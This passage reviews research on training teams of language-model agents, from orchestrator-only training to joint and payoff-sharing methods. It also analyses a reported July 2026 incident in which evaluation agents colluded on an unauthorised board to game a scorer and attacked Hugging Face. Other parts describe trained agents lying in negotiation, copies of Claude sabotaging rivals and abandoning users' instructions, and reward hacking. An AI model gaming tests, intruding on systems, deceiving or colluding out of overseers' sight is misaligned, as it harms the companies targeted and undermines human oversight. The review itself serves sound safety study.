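PARL, the basic Conductor and *COLLATOR* use the team's result to train only the orchestrator, changing how it plans and delegates. This is ordinary single-agent training in which some of the tools are language models. The orchestrator could come to value the finished report without ever treating the workers as partners. Such training can produce an orchestrator with a goal and workers that follow their roles, but it can't by itself produce a team in which every member values the result.

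Training only the orchestrator still puts indirect pressure on the team's behaviour, because the orchestrator can learn which workers to use and how to instruct them. Suppose one model often stops to question data it finds suspicious, and this lowers the team's score. The orchestrator might learn to ask for "the figure only", or to give the work to a less careful model. The team would then be less cautious even though none of its workers had changed. This kind of selection is realistic, since the Conductor learned to favour its three strongest workers.

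Whether the workers learn nothing also depends on which weights they run on. In Moonshot's tests of the finished swarm, the workers were "K2.5-based". They probably ran on the final weights, in which case each worker was a copy of a model that had learned to orchestrate. Some of that learning could carry over to a worker's task, depending on how similar the two roles are. Knowing when to start workers is of little use to an agent with one narrow subtask, but judging whether a source answers the question is useful in both roles. Attention to what the complete answer needs may also be useful in both, and could lead a worker to look beyond its assigned subtask.

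A developer could also use each newly trained orchestrator as the frozen worker in the next round, so workers would get the benefit of the orchestrator's training one round late. This would still differ from joint training, because no update would directly correct the model's behavior as a worker. If a worker withheld a finding and the score fell, the update would change how the orchestrator asks for findings, and would change the tendency to withhold them only by accident.

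In one variant, the Conductor can name itself as a worker, so the orchestrator and the workers are no longer separate. A second call then receives the first plan and the latest answer, and either returns that answer or writes a new plan. Sakana AI trained this version for 20 more updates, with rewards for both rounds. Its score rose from 37.8% to 40.0% on one programming benchmark and from 81.3% to 82.3% on a set of science questions, and stayed the same on the competition mathematics. The caller and the copy it calls share weights, and both learn from the result. But the second copy plans again instead of researching one part, so the pair is closer to a single agent revising its plan than to the bus team.

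A direct test for Kimi K2.5 would have the same orchestrator direct workers from before and after PARL training, using briefs that omit something the final answer needs. If the later workers supplied the missing part more often, they would have learned to do more than their role required. Moonshot has released the final weights, but the test also requires the earlier checkpoint, and preferably a third model given the same amount of extra training on tasks it did alone.

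## Experiments that train the workers as well

Joint training includes the workers' tokens in the update. If the grid worker spends half its time on irrelevant tariffs and the bus report scores badly, the update makes that behavior less likely, regardless of what the orchestrator learns about writing briefs. One practical problem is that rollouts differ in how many workers they contain and how much each worker writes.

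### From the team's score to a worker's tokens

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to collect facts about many items and arrange them in a table. All the agents share the same weights. The orchestrator's only tool starts up to ten workers at once. The workers can search and read pages but can't start workers of their own, because nested delegation badly destabilised training. The reward depends mainly on how well the finished table matches a reference answer, and the advantage is flat.

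A rollout with twenty workers contains far more text than one with four, so it would dominate a plain sum over tokens. Xu and colleagues therefore average twice, first over each agent's tokens and then over the agents. Leaving out the limits on step size, one rollout contributes

$$A\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})$$

with the same symbols as in the team's policy gradient. Xu and colleagues say that this reduces a common failure, in which the orchestrator keeps starting workers without improving the answer. The averaging also decides how much each role learns. An orchestrator with four workers supplies a fifth of the terms, and one with ten workers an eleventh. A token from an agent that writes 100 tokens counts ten times as much as one from an agent that writes 1,000. Strictly, the update is no longer the gradient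 of the team's expected reward, because these weights depend on what the agents did.

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, use separate models for the orchestrator and the worker. They argue that planning and searching involve different kinds of text, so a shared model would specialise less. Their method, M-GRPO, trains the worker on the same number of runs from every rollout, which gives each rollout the same weight in the worker's training. The number is chosen to cover about 99% of cases, and was eight in their set-up. If the orchestrator called the worker twice, the trainer adds six random duplicates of those two runs. If it called the worker eleven times, the trainer drops three runs at random.

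The orchestrator earns its reward for a correct final answer in a valid format. The worker's reward has three parts:

$$R_{\text{worker}} = \beta_1\, r_{\text{format}} + \beta_2\, r_{\text{team}} + \beta_3\, r_{\text{own}}$$

Here $r_{\text{team}}$ is the correctness of the orchestrator's final answer, and $r_{\text{own}}$ is a language model's judgement of how well the worker did its own subtask. A worker whose output has an invalid format gets no reward. The last term is a private bonus like the one that gave worker A an incentive to withhold its battery finding, and A's switching point corresponds here to $\beta_3/\beta_2 = 0.4$. A trainer might well choose these numbers to teach good use of tools, without considering whether they give the worker an incentive separate from the team's.

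### Better scores, with and without a team

On the 200 tasks of WideSearch, Xu and colleagues' team of agents scored 40.0 on a measure that combines how many of the required entries it found and how many of its entries were right. DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 41.3 working alone. Xu and colleagues also trained a single agent on the same data, and tested both it and the team on seven sets of ordinary factual questions.

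| Test | Arrangement | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | One agent | 20.1 | 28.1 | 8.0 |
| WideSearch | Team | 31.2 | 40.0 | 8.8 |
| Factual questions | One agent | 48.3 | 57.0 | 8.7 |
| Factual questions | Team | 51.3 | 59.0 | 7.7 |

The team gained about as much from training as the single agent did. It was 11.1 points ahead on WideSearch before training and 11.9 points ahead afterwards, so nearly all of its lead came from having a team. Training may still have taught the agents something about working together. When the number of workers rose to ten, the trained team kept improving but the untrained team got worse, probably because its orchestrator couldn't resolve the workers' conflicting answers.

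To see which role had improved, Xu and colleagues put the trained model in one role and the original model in the other. Using the trained model in either role raised the WideSearch score by a similar amount, and using it in both gave the highest score. However, this doesn't show what training only the orchestrator would have achieved, because the model used as the orchestrator had also learned from its work as a worker.

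Hong and colleagues did make that comparison, and report that M-GRPO consistently beat both a single agent trained with GRPO and a team with frozen workers on three benchmarks of web research and general assistance. Training the workers therefore seems to improve performance. But frozen workers can't improve at either searching or teamwork, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trained workers became better teammates or just better searchers.

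### Training together or apart

An early study asked this question directly. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, trained language models to debate. Each model answers a question independently, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over several turns. A second network, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. Averaged over how the discussion might continue, agent $i$'s reward for its answer $s_{i,t}$ in turn $t$ is

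$$R_{i,t} = \frac{V(s_{i,t}) + \sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\bar V_{t'}}{\sum_{t'\geq t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}}$$

where $V$ is the verifier's score, $\bar V_{t'}$ is the average score of all the agents' answers in a later turn, and $\gamma$ sets how much later turns count. With two turns and $\gamma = 1$, a half-formed idea that scores 0.4 but lifts the next round's average to 0.9 earns 0.65. A safe answer that scores 0.6 and leaves the average at 0.6 earns 0.6. The agents' interests are close but not identical, since each one's current answer counts only for itself.

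Park and colleagues argue from a simple game that training one model alone won't make it collaborate. Suppose a hard problem yields only if both agents offer unfinished ideas in the first of two turns. Offering an idea earns $R_{\text{col}} = 0.4$ in that turn and a conventional attempt earns $R_{\text{ind}} = 0.6$. If both agents offer ideas, each earns $R_{\text{syn}} = 1$ in the second turn, and otherwise 0.6. If the partner offers ideas with probability $\pi$, offering one pays when

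$$(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \geq R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$$

which here means that $\pi$ is at least 0.5. A model that practises with an unhelpful partner therefore learns to work alone, while two models that learn together can each become the partner that the other needs. In simulations with 10 and 20 turns, an agent with a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating even when the partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time. Two agents optimised together collaborated much more. This is conditional cooperation.

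In the experiments with language models, Park and colleagues report that training the models individually was not enough to make them collaborate effectively, and that training them jointly improved their performance as debaters. The benefit carried over to new kinds of task, for example from judging whether one sentence follows from another to mathematics. This suggests that the models learned a general skill, such as when to accept another agent's correction. But the new tasks kept the debate format, so the transfer is only weak evidence of how the models would treat each other outside debates.

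Park and colleagues described their study as among the first to train a whole system of language models by reinforcement learning. Later work has moved from debates to teams with tools, and much of it focuses on how to compare attempts fairly and how to keep workers from dominating the training update when there are many of them. Later results only partly support the claim that models must train together.

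### Three kinds of team

Zeng and colleagues provide the most careful comparison so far. They trained three kinds of team on mathematics and programming, with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

- In the *retry* team, a generator answers and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism. The generator gets up to three attempts in mathematics and two in programming.
- In the *voting* team, three generators answer independently and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
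- The *delegating* team is the one described earlier, with a planner, three workers and a synthesizer.

Zeng and colleagues trained each team once with shared weights and once with separate weights for each role, making 36 runs. They again rewarded every role for the final answer. The table compares these runs with copies trained alone and then placed in the same structure, using the percentage of problems solved at each run's best point. Differences of about two percentage points or less are within the noise.

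| Team | Parameters | Maths, separate weights | Maths, shared weights | Maths, copies trained alone | Code, separate weights | Code, shared weights | Code, copies trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 0.6bn | 39.5 | 29.5 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| Retry | 1.7bn | 57.6 | 50.5 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 16.2 | 19.6 |
| Retry | 4bn | 75.2 | 65.8 | 71.9 | 30.3 | 38.1 | 39.3 |
| Voting | 0.6bn | 28.5 | 28.3 | 32.1 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
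| Voting | 1.7bn | 50.9 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 18.9 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Voting | 4bn | 68.1 | 59.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 | 29.7 | 35.8 |
| Delegating | 0.6bn | 36.0 | 31.6 | 37.7 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Delegating | 1.7bn | 55.5 | 52.3 | 58.5 | 21.8 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Delegating | 4bn | 67.9 | 69.6 | 76.1 | 33.6 | 31.3 | 40.0 |

Only the retry team with separate weights clearly beat copies trained alone, and it did so in every case except programming with the largest model. For the delegating team, which is the closest to the bus team, joint training looks worse as the models grow. With separate weights, the delegating team trailed the copies in mathematics by about 2, 3 and 8 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and the runs stopped at different times, so this may not be a real trend. If it is, larger models need less special training to work in such a team.

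The delegating team's workers also did worse individually. At 1.7 billion parameters, they solved 37% of the mathematics problems when Zeng and colleagues graded the workers' own answers, compared with 50% for the model trained alone. Workers can fall behind in this way without trading their own accuracy for the team's. In the voting team, the generators stayed behind the model trained alone even when the trainer scored each one on its own answer.

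Each attempt by the retry team had a length limit, and many hit it before reaching an answer. Through joint training, the generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right, and otherwise to finish on a later attempt. The evaluator learned to send unfinished work back. At 1.7 billion parameters, however, it had hardly any ability to recognise a mistaken answer. It returned 683 of the 756 wrong attempts that had hit the limit, but only 2 of the 99 wrong attempts that were finished.

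Simpler methods perform nearly as well as this strategy. A fixed rule that retries every cut-off attempt did about as well as the trained evaluator at the two larger model sizes. The 4-billion-parameter model trained alone solved 73.3% of the mathematics problems with the same retries, and 76.3% with one attempt and three times the space. The retry team solved 75.2% and used about twice as many tokens as the single long attempt.

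In debate, as in the retry team, agents respond to each other over several turns. In the voting and delegating teams, the three solvers never see each other's work. This difference may explain why Park and colleagues found joint training necessary, while most of Zeng and colleagues' teams did as well without it. We expect joint training to matter most when a worker has to ask questions, hand over half-finished work or correct another worker.

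### Why shared weights learned more slowly

Teams with separate weights usually learned faster and reached higher peak performance. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how training averages over tokens. In mathematics, the evaluator, aggregator and synthesizer write much less than the agents that solve the problems. If each output counts equally, a 40-token verdict counts as much as a 4,000-token solution, so the shared model learns a lot about giving verdicts and little about solving problems. When Zeng and colleagues made longer outputs count more in the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team, the shared model needed 136 training steps instead of 281 to make most of its gains. *Stronger-MAS* found that whether shared or separate weights worked better depended on the task and the size of the model, so sharing weights probably does not slow learning in general.

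Teams with separate weights had a different problem. The 1.7-billion-parameter voting team rose to 50.9% in mathematics and then fell to 40.7% over the next 110 steps. Its generators took three optimizer steps for every one the aggregator took, and merging those steps delayed the decline. Similar declines occurred when each generator received its own score and when there was no team, so a decline during training does not necessarily mean that a team has stopped cooperating.

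These results come from small models without tools, on problems that one agent can solve. The teams and the single agents also didn't get equal amounts of computation. Teams that work on long projects may have more to learn from training together.

### When each copy keeps its own payoff

Giving separate rewards to agents whose interests conflict has a much clearer effect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in a given round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers left out the game's name and called the moves A and B so that the models couldn't recall advice about it. In the second game, the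 players divide hats, books and balls that are worth different amounts to each of them.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players send one message each and then claim coins. Suppose there are ten coins, equal claims split them evenly, and each player has the winning hand half the time. A *sharer* claims all ten coins when its hand wins and none when it loses, while a *grabber* always claims ten. Their average points per round are then:

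| Players | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharer and sharer | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Grabber and grabber | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| Sharer and grabber | 25 | 52.5 | 77.5 |

A player earns slightly more by grabbing, whatever the other player does, but two grabbers each earn little more than half as much as two sharers. When Piche and colleagues rewarded each player for its own payoff, every model they trained became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models had been more cooperative before training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

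Both players used the same weights throughout, so copies of one model learned to take from each other. The theory predicts this when the trainer scores each copy separately.

Piche and colleagues then rewarded each player for the sum of both payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, the models learned to share and earned the maximum possible total when playing each other. But they kept sharing with models that had learned to grab, and earned much less than those partners. The summed reward favours sharing even with a grabber, at least within a round, because a sharer that starts grabbing raises its own average from 25 to 27.5 but lowers the total from 77.5 to 55. An agent that wanted the highest total would let itself be exploited unless it expected retaliation to change the other player's behaviour.

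The greedy training also produced deception. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model practised Trust-and-Split against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model whose weights stayed fixed. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano, sometimes by misstating whose hand was stronger and proposing a split that favoured itself. Piche and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of its cost, so it is uncertain how reliably such training leads to lying.

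Their remedy, *Advantage Alignment*, leaves each player with its own payoff but changes the advantage in the update to

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the two players' advantages in round $t$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction and $\gamma$ discounts distant rounds. The sum measures how well the first player has done so far. Take $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and a move that costs the first player 1 and gives the second player 1. If the first player's earlier advantages add up to +2, the corrected advantage is −1 + 2 = +1, and training reinforces the generous move. If they add up to −2, it is −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages it. The player learns to be generous to partners who have treated it well.

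In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In the item-splitting game, they reached about 86% of the full cooperative payoff and lost little to players who always defected. In Trust-and-Split, six of eight training runs learned the efficient way to share. When Piche and colleagues trained new greedy agents against those six, the new agents learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave them a higher payoff. Since these agents are trained to cooperate conditionally, a team of them could be harder for an outsider to exploit than one trained on the plain sum.

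### Cooperation from varied opponents

Agents can also learn to cooperate when each is rewarded only for its own payoff and the trainer doesn't correct the advantage. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, 2026) trained small recurrent networks, which are not language models, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1.

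Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a simple fixed strategy. The trainer generated each fixed strategy by randomly choosing its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The networks had to infer from an opponent's moves which kind it was. They learned to cooperate with each other under two learning methods, but ended up defecting if the fixed strategies were removed or if the trainer identified the opponent at the start.

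Weis and colleagues begin their explanation with training against varied opponents, which teaches a network to adapt during a game and so leaves it open to extortion. When they froze such a network and trained a second one against it, the second network learned to steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two networks that had learned to extort then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. But with one of the two learning methods, some of these pairs later went back to defecting.

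Weis and colleagues suggest that this could also work for language models, which learn from very varied material and adapt to what they read. Piche and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. Their models had that background but still became greedy, and practising against earlier versions of themselves made no noticeable difference. However, earlier versions of one model are much less varied than random strategies, so these experiments don't really test the idea on language models.

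### Learned behaviour and motives

Trust-and-Split gives the clearest evidence of how behavior depends on whose payoffs the reward includes. With the game and training method unchanged, adding the other player's payoff to the reward led the players to share instead of grab. In the experiments with varied opponents, the networks cooperated even though each learned only from its own payoff, so we can't tell from cooperation alone which reward produced it.

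Most of these studies measure task scores, which would rise whether the members came to value the team's result or just got better at their roles. The retry team's evaluator looks like a role-follower, because it learned a narrow rule that was useful to one partner. The sharers are harder to classify, since they may value the total or may just have learned to claim coins only with a winning hand. A tester could give them an unfamiliar game in which the most helpful move looks nothing like sharing coins, and tell them that each keeps only its own payoff. If they still chose the move with the highest total, and the same model before training did not, the training would have taught them more than a rule for dividing coins.

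## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as evidence about multi-agent training

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The agents used the board mostly to find ways to pass without doing the tasks as intended. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the automated scorer worked. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model.

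Each agent had its own task and its own score, yet some gave up their chance of passing to help the others. A shared reward in training could explain this, but so could several other things.

### OpenAI's account of the training

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that it trains its frontier models to communicate with each other through a collaboration tool. A model with this tool can start a few subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs after the incident, it found rare cases of agents collaborating without the tool. An agent would leave a note in a shared service, often as a reminder to itself or to test the service. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present and start using the service to contact them. In OpenAI's example, an agent posts its answer to one test question and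 asks for the answer to another.

OpenAI believes that this behaviour began as generalisation from training with the tool, where working with other agents is rewarded. Training then reinforced the improvised version as well. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were using an earlier unauthorised board, so in July it may have been repeating something close to what it had practised. This makes the incident weaker evidence that authorised team training generalises to very different situations.

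OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication during one training run that contributed to this model. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, while the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data that the agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. Training seems to have reinforced the particular exchanges that helped agents score, rather than making the model more likely to communicate with other agents in general, which should have raised the overall rate too. But this is a single run, and the serious cases were rare enough that OpenAI plotted them on an expanded scale.

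OpenAI has not disclosed how it rewards agents that use the collaboration tool. It might score the team's result, each agent's own result or some mixture. Agents could learn to swap answers, as in OpenAI's illustration, without a team reward, because an agent that gives away one answer and receives another can raise its own score. If the trainer scores each agent alone, the update reinforces everything the agent did in the successful attempt, including giving away an answer.

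Sacrifice is harder to explain this way. An agent that helps others by ruining its own attempt gets a lower score, so individual scoring should discourage sacrifice. But if no agent can solve the task, every attempt scores zero, a method such as GRPO gives each attempt an advantage of zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages helping.

### Agents that gave up their own scores

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the messages and reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked.

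Many of the agents on the board had tasks they could not solve as intended. They could work out the expected answer another way, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for it. An agent that had already seen its answer called itself "poisoned". The agents wanted to find a way around this by running experiments, but each experiment would probably ruin the attempt of the agent that ran it. One coordinating agent appointed recruiters to look for volunteers with little budget left.

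The agent KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It later tried to postpone it for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget. It then decided that the information was valuable to many agents and that its own prospects were already poor. It appears to have run the experiment.

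A second agent still had a very large budget and doubted that ending its run early was a good trade. The others told it to make the sacrifice, and it agreed, reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero". A third agent announced a risky test to the board, and its record stops right after the test. The other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned each other not to repeat the test.

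The agent called 49903 had proposed an experiment that would send the others information about the scorer after the agent running it had submitted its answer and stopped. Several agents tried this, and one described doing so as altruistic because it would never see the result. Agent 49903 prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission but deleted it minutes before submitting. It put the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20% and thought the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases.

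The agents gave up more in these sacrifices than they thought. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so a poisoned agent could have passed just by submitting it. But the agents' motives depend on what they believed, and most of the volunteers whose reasoning the investigators quote expected to fail anyway. An agent that expected to fail would make the same choice even if it cared mostly about its own score and only very slightly about others. Better evidence of concern for other agents is the help from agents that still had something to lose, and the large amount of information that agents shared with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents trying to free-ride on others' work.

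### Joining the attack, and declining to

Altruism was less prominent in the decision to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
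| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

The two most common reasons would appeal to an agent that wanted only its own passing score. A general way to mislead the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so each of them stood to gain from working together. Most of the cooperation in the attack can therefore be explained without assuming that the agents shared a goal.

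Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, although agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined entirely because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had found the credentials used at the start of the attack.

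A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. One dropped the idea because reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to report. Some reported their concerns to the message board instead. They seem to have been following a role in which the board was their chain of command.

These findings may not apply to agents that never reached the main board. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records. OpenAI had selected most of them by searching for agents that interacted with the board, and a smaller set by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators traced 100 random messages back to their senders and concluded that the records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, the records leave out the tens of thousands of agents that never got there. Anderson, in *Lessons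 from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, which may have made it more receptive to what it read there.

The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they worried that its summaries interpreted the agents' reasoning too charitably or made their coordination look too impressive. They did not check the labels in the table carefully. The evidence for the individual cases of sacrifice is stronger because it quotes the agents' reasoning, but nobody has counted how many agents were asked to give up their scores and refused.

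### Shared rewards or instructions from the board

One explanation that spread after the incident is that OpenAI had trained groups of agents on the sum of their scores. If agent $j$ scores $s_j$, each of the $n$ agents would receive

$$r_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

Suppose an agent has a chance $p$ of passing, and can give it up to run an experiment that raises every other agent's chance by $\delta$. Under the summed reward, the experiment pays when

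$$(n-1)\,\delta > p$$

Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of passing, and one gives up its chance to run an experiment that raises the other four to 20%. The expected number of passes rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but an agent scored only on its own result would lose its 10% chance and gain nothing. If training on the group's total taught the model to make this sacrifice when the group gains more, it might keep doing so in an evaluation that scores each agent separately, much as kin selection can produce animals that help relatives without calculating relatedness.

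The summed-reward explanation requires agents that each submit an answer. An ordinary worker reports to its orchestrator and has no score of its own, so training it on the orchestrator's result would not teach it to give up its own score for a higher total. Anderson notes that public information shows only subagent training at the leading developers. The explanation therefore assumes a form of training that OpenAI has not said it uses.

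The main rival explanation is that subagent training itself teaches models to follow assigned roles. If the trainer reinforces workers when the orchestrator's result is good, as Xu and colleagues do, a worker can earn the full reward by following its role. A model with this habit that finds a board full of assignments will carry them out. It doesn't treat them as conflicting with its own score, because it learned to follow instructions. The explanation would fail if OpenAI kept its workers frozen, as Moonshot did.

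If the summed reward explains why agents help each other, we would expect them to weigh the group's gain against their own loss even when nobody asks for help. Their help would instead depend on who asks, and how insistently, if they are following instructions.

Several observations favour the explanation that agents were following instructions. Many of the costly experiments went through recruiters, who explicitly ordered agents to proceed. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to the same coordinator. That coordinator was itself poisoned and sought the results for its own task, so the agents that obeyed it were helping an agent they did not know to get something it needed. An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that training to collaborate could explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions, but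 the investigation did not cover causes in training.

Other observations fit the summed reward better. The first agents to try 49903's experiment did so without being recruited, and at least one gave an altruistic reason. 49903 then compared the likely benefit with the risk to its own task and withdrew. A summed reward would favour that too, because the agent's own score is part of the sum. Simple obedience doesn't explain either decision, though an agent mainly trying to pass would also have withdrawn.

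KAM1196A's case fits both accounts. It first spoke of obeying and later of the total benefit, and the message that persuaded it combined pressure with an argument about how many agents would gain. To tell the two accounts apart, a tester would need to order agents to make pointless sacrifices and also give them chances to make useful ones that nobody had requested. The incident included some of those chances but, as far as the published cases show, no orders to make a pointless sacrifice. Probably both motives were present and their proportions differed between agents.

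A third explanation, proposed in the LessWrong post *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, requires no team training. *Liquid intelligence* describes one argument of this kind, that an agent playing against an exact copy of itself has a strong reason to cooperate because the copy will tend to make the same choice. This could explain why agents warmed to each other so quickly. It explains less well why the recruiters singled out agents with little left to lose, because a poisoned agent and a healthy one are in different positions even if they have the same weights. A commenter on the first post doubts that training on tasks with checkable answers leads directly to self-sacrifice, but allows that such training with a common payoff could build cooperative habits that show up later.

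### Copies of Claude that did not cooperate

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that agents don't cooperate this readily just because they are copies of the same model. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the players could talk, similar reasoning led copies of Claude to settle on the same strategy and then defect at the same moment, which lost the group much of its reward.

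Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together. Two of its models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. A newer model, Sonnet 5, worked on shared files and still got most of its contributions accepted. In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about each other. All the models tested began by sabotaging their rivals, but 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the copies held a contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions and accepted the winner. An agent can therefore give up its assigned goal because of a bargain, which is closer to conditional cooperation than to sacrifice for a shared aim.

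These results are not a clean control group, though some people have treated them as one, assuming that Claude had no multi-agent training. Anthropic does not say whether the models had any, and Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents much as OpenAI does. The situations also differ too much, since OpenAI's agents shared a problem and gained from the same discoveries, whereas Anthropic deliberately set the three copies against each other.

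Instances of Claude have also coordinated without permission. Anderson reports that during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. He considers the case less egregious than OpenAI's. It suggests that improvised cooperation is not limited to one developer's training, though the case would be more informative if Anthropic disclosed how it trains agents to work together.

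### Impossible tasks and the missing comparison

Impossible tasks were a major reason the agents started communicating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. A persistent agent with an impossible task would keep working instead of finishing and stopping, so it had both the time and a reason to look for help.

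OpenAI's review also found that agents increasingly gamed their tasks over the training runs behind the incident, for example by copying a reference answer they weren't supposed to see. In one of these runs, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for tools they weren't meant to use, and training rewarded them when this worked. This is *reward hacking*, earning a reward in a way the trainer didn't intend. A model trained this way could treat other agents as another useful resource, without valuing them or their results. Reward hacking is a good explanation for why agents looked for a way to cheat, but a poor one for why some agents gave up on their own scores.

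The behaviour also depended on the setting. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A strong and stable collective goal should vary less with the setting. However, the test measured attacks on infrastructure, not willingness to help other agents, and the same instructions might affect the two differently.

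To find out what the multi-agent training contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model without it, keeping the impossible tasks and the opportunities to cheat, and give both versions access to a board. Nobody has published such a comparison.

OpenAI plans to extend its multi-agent training so that agents resist manipulation through channels they can't verify. If the agents were mostly following instructions, teaching them to distrust unknown senders should remove much of the problem. The training would be less effective on an agent that had come to value the group's success, because that agent could decide to help the group without being instructed to.

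## How far developers already train teams, and how soon they will train whole ones

In September 2026 OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working together on one mathematics problem. But running a team doesn't change its members' weights, so the use of a large team is weak evidence that its members were ever trained on a shared result. The training that developers have disclosed is more modest, and small research projects have gone further than the leading companies say they have.

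| Stage | Early public evidence | At a leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator learns to delegate | Sakana AI's Conductor (2025), Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Documented at Moonshot AI |
| Models learn to use a tool for working with other agents | OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident | Documented at OpenAI |
| Workers learn from the team's result | Park and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues (both 2025) | Possible at DeepSeek and OpenAI |
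| Every member learns from one collective signal | Xu and colleagues (2026, 4 billion parameters), Avalon-M1 (2026, 120 billion) | Unknown |
| Hundreds or thousands of agents learn together | Only teams in use | Unknown |

### Moonshot's larger swarms

Moonshot released its agent swarm with Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026 and a larger version with K2.6 on 20 April. Zhang gives the first version's limits as 100 workers and 1,500 steps. The K2.6 version can run 300 workers and make more than 4,000 tool calls in one task, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator in both versions.

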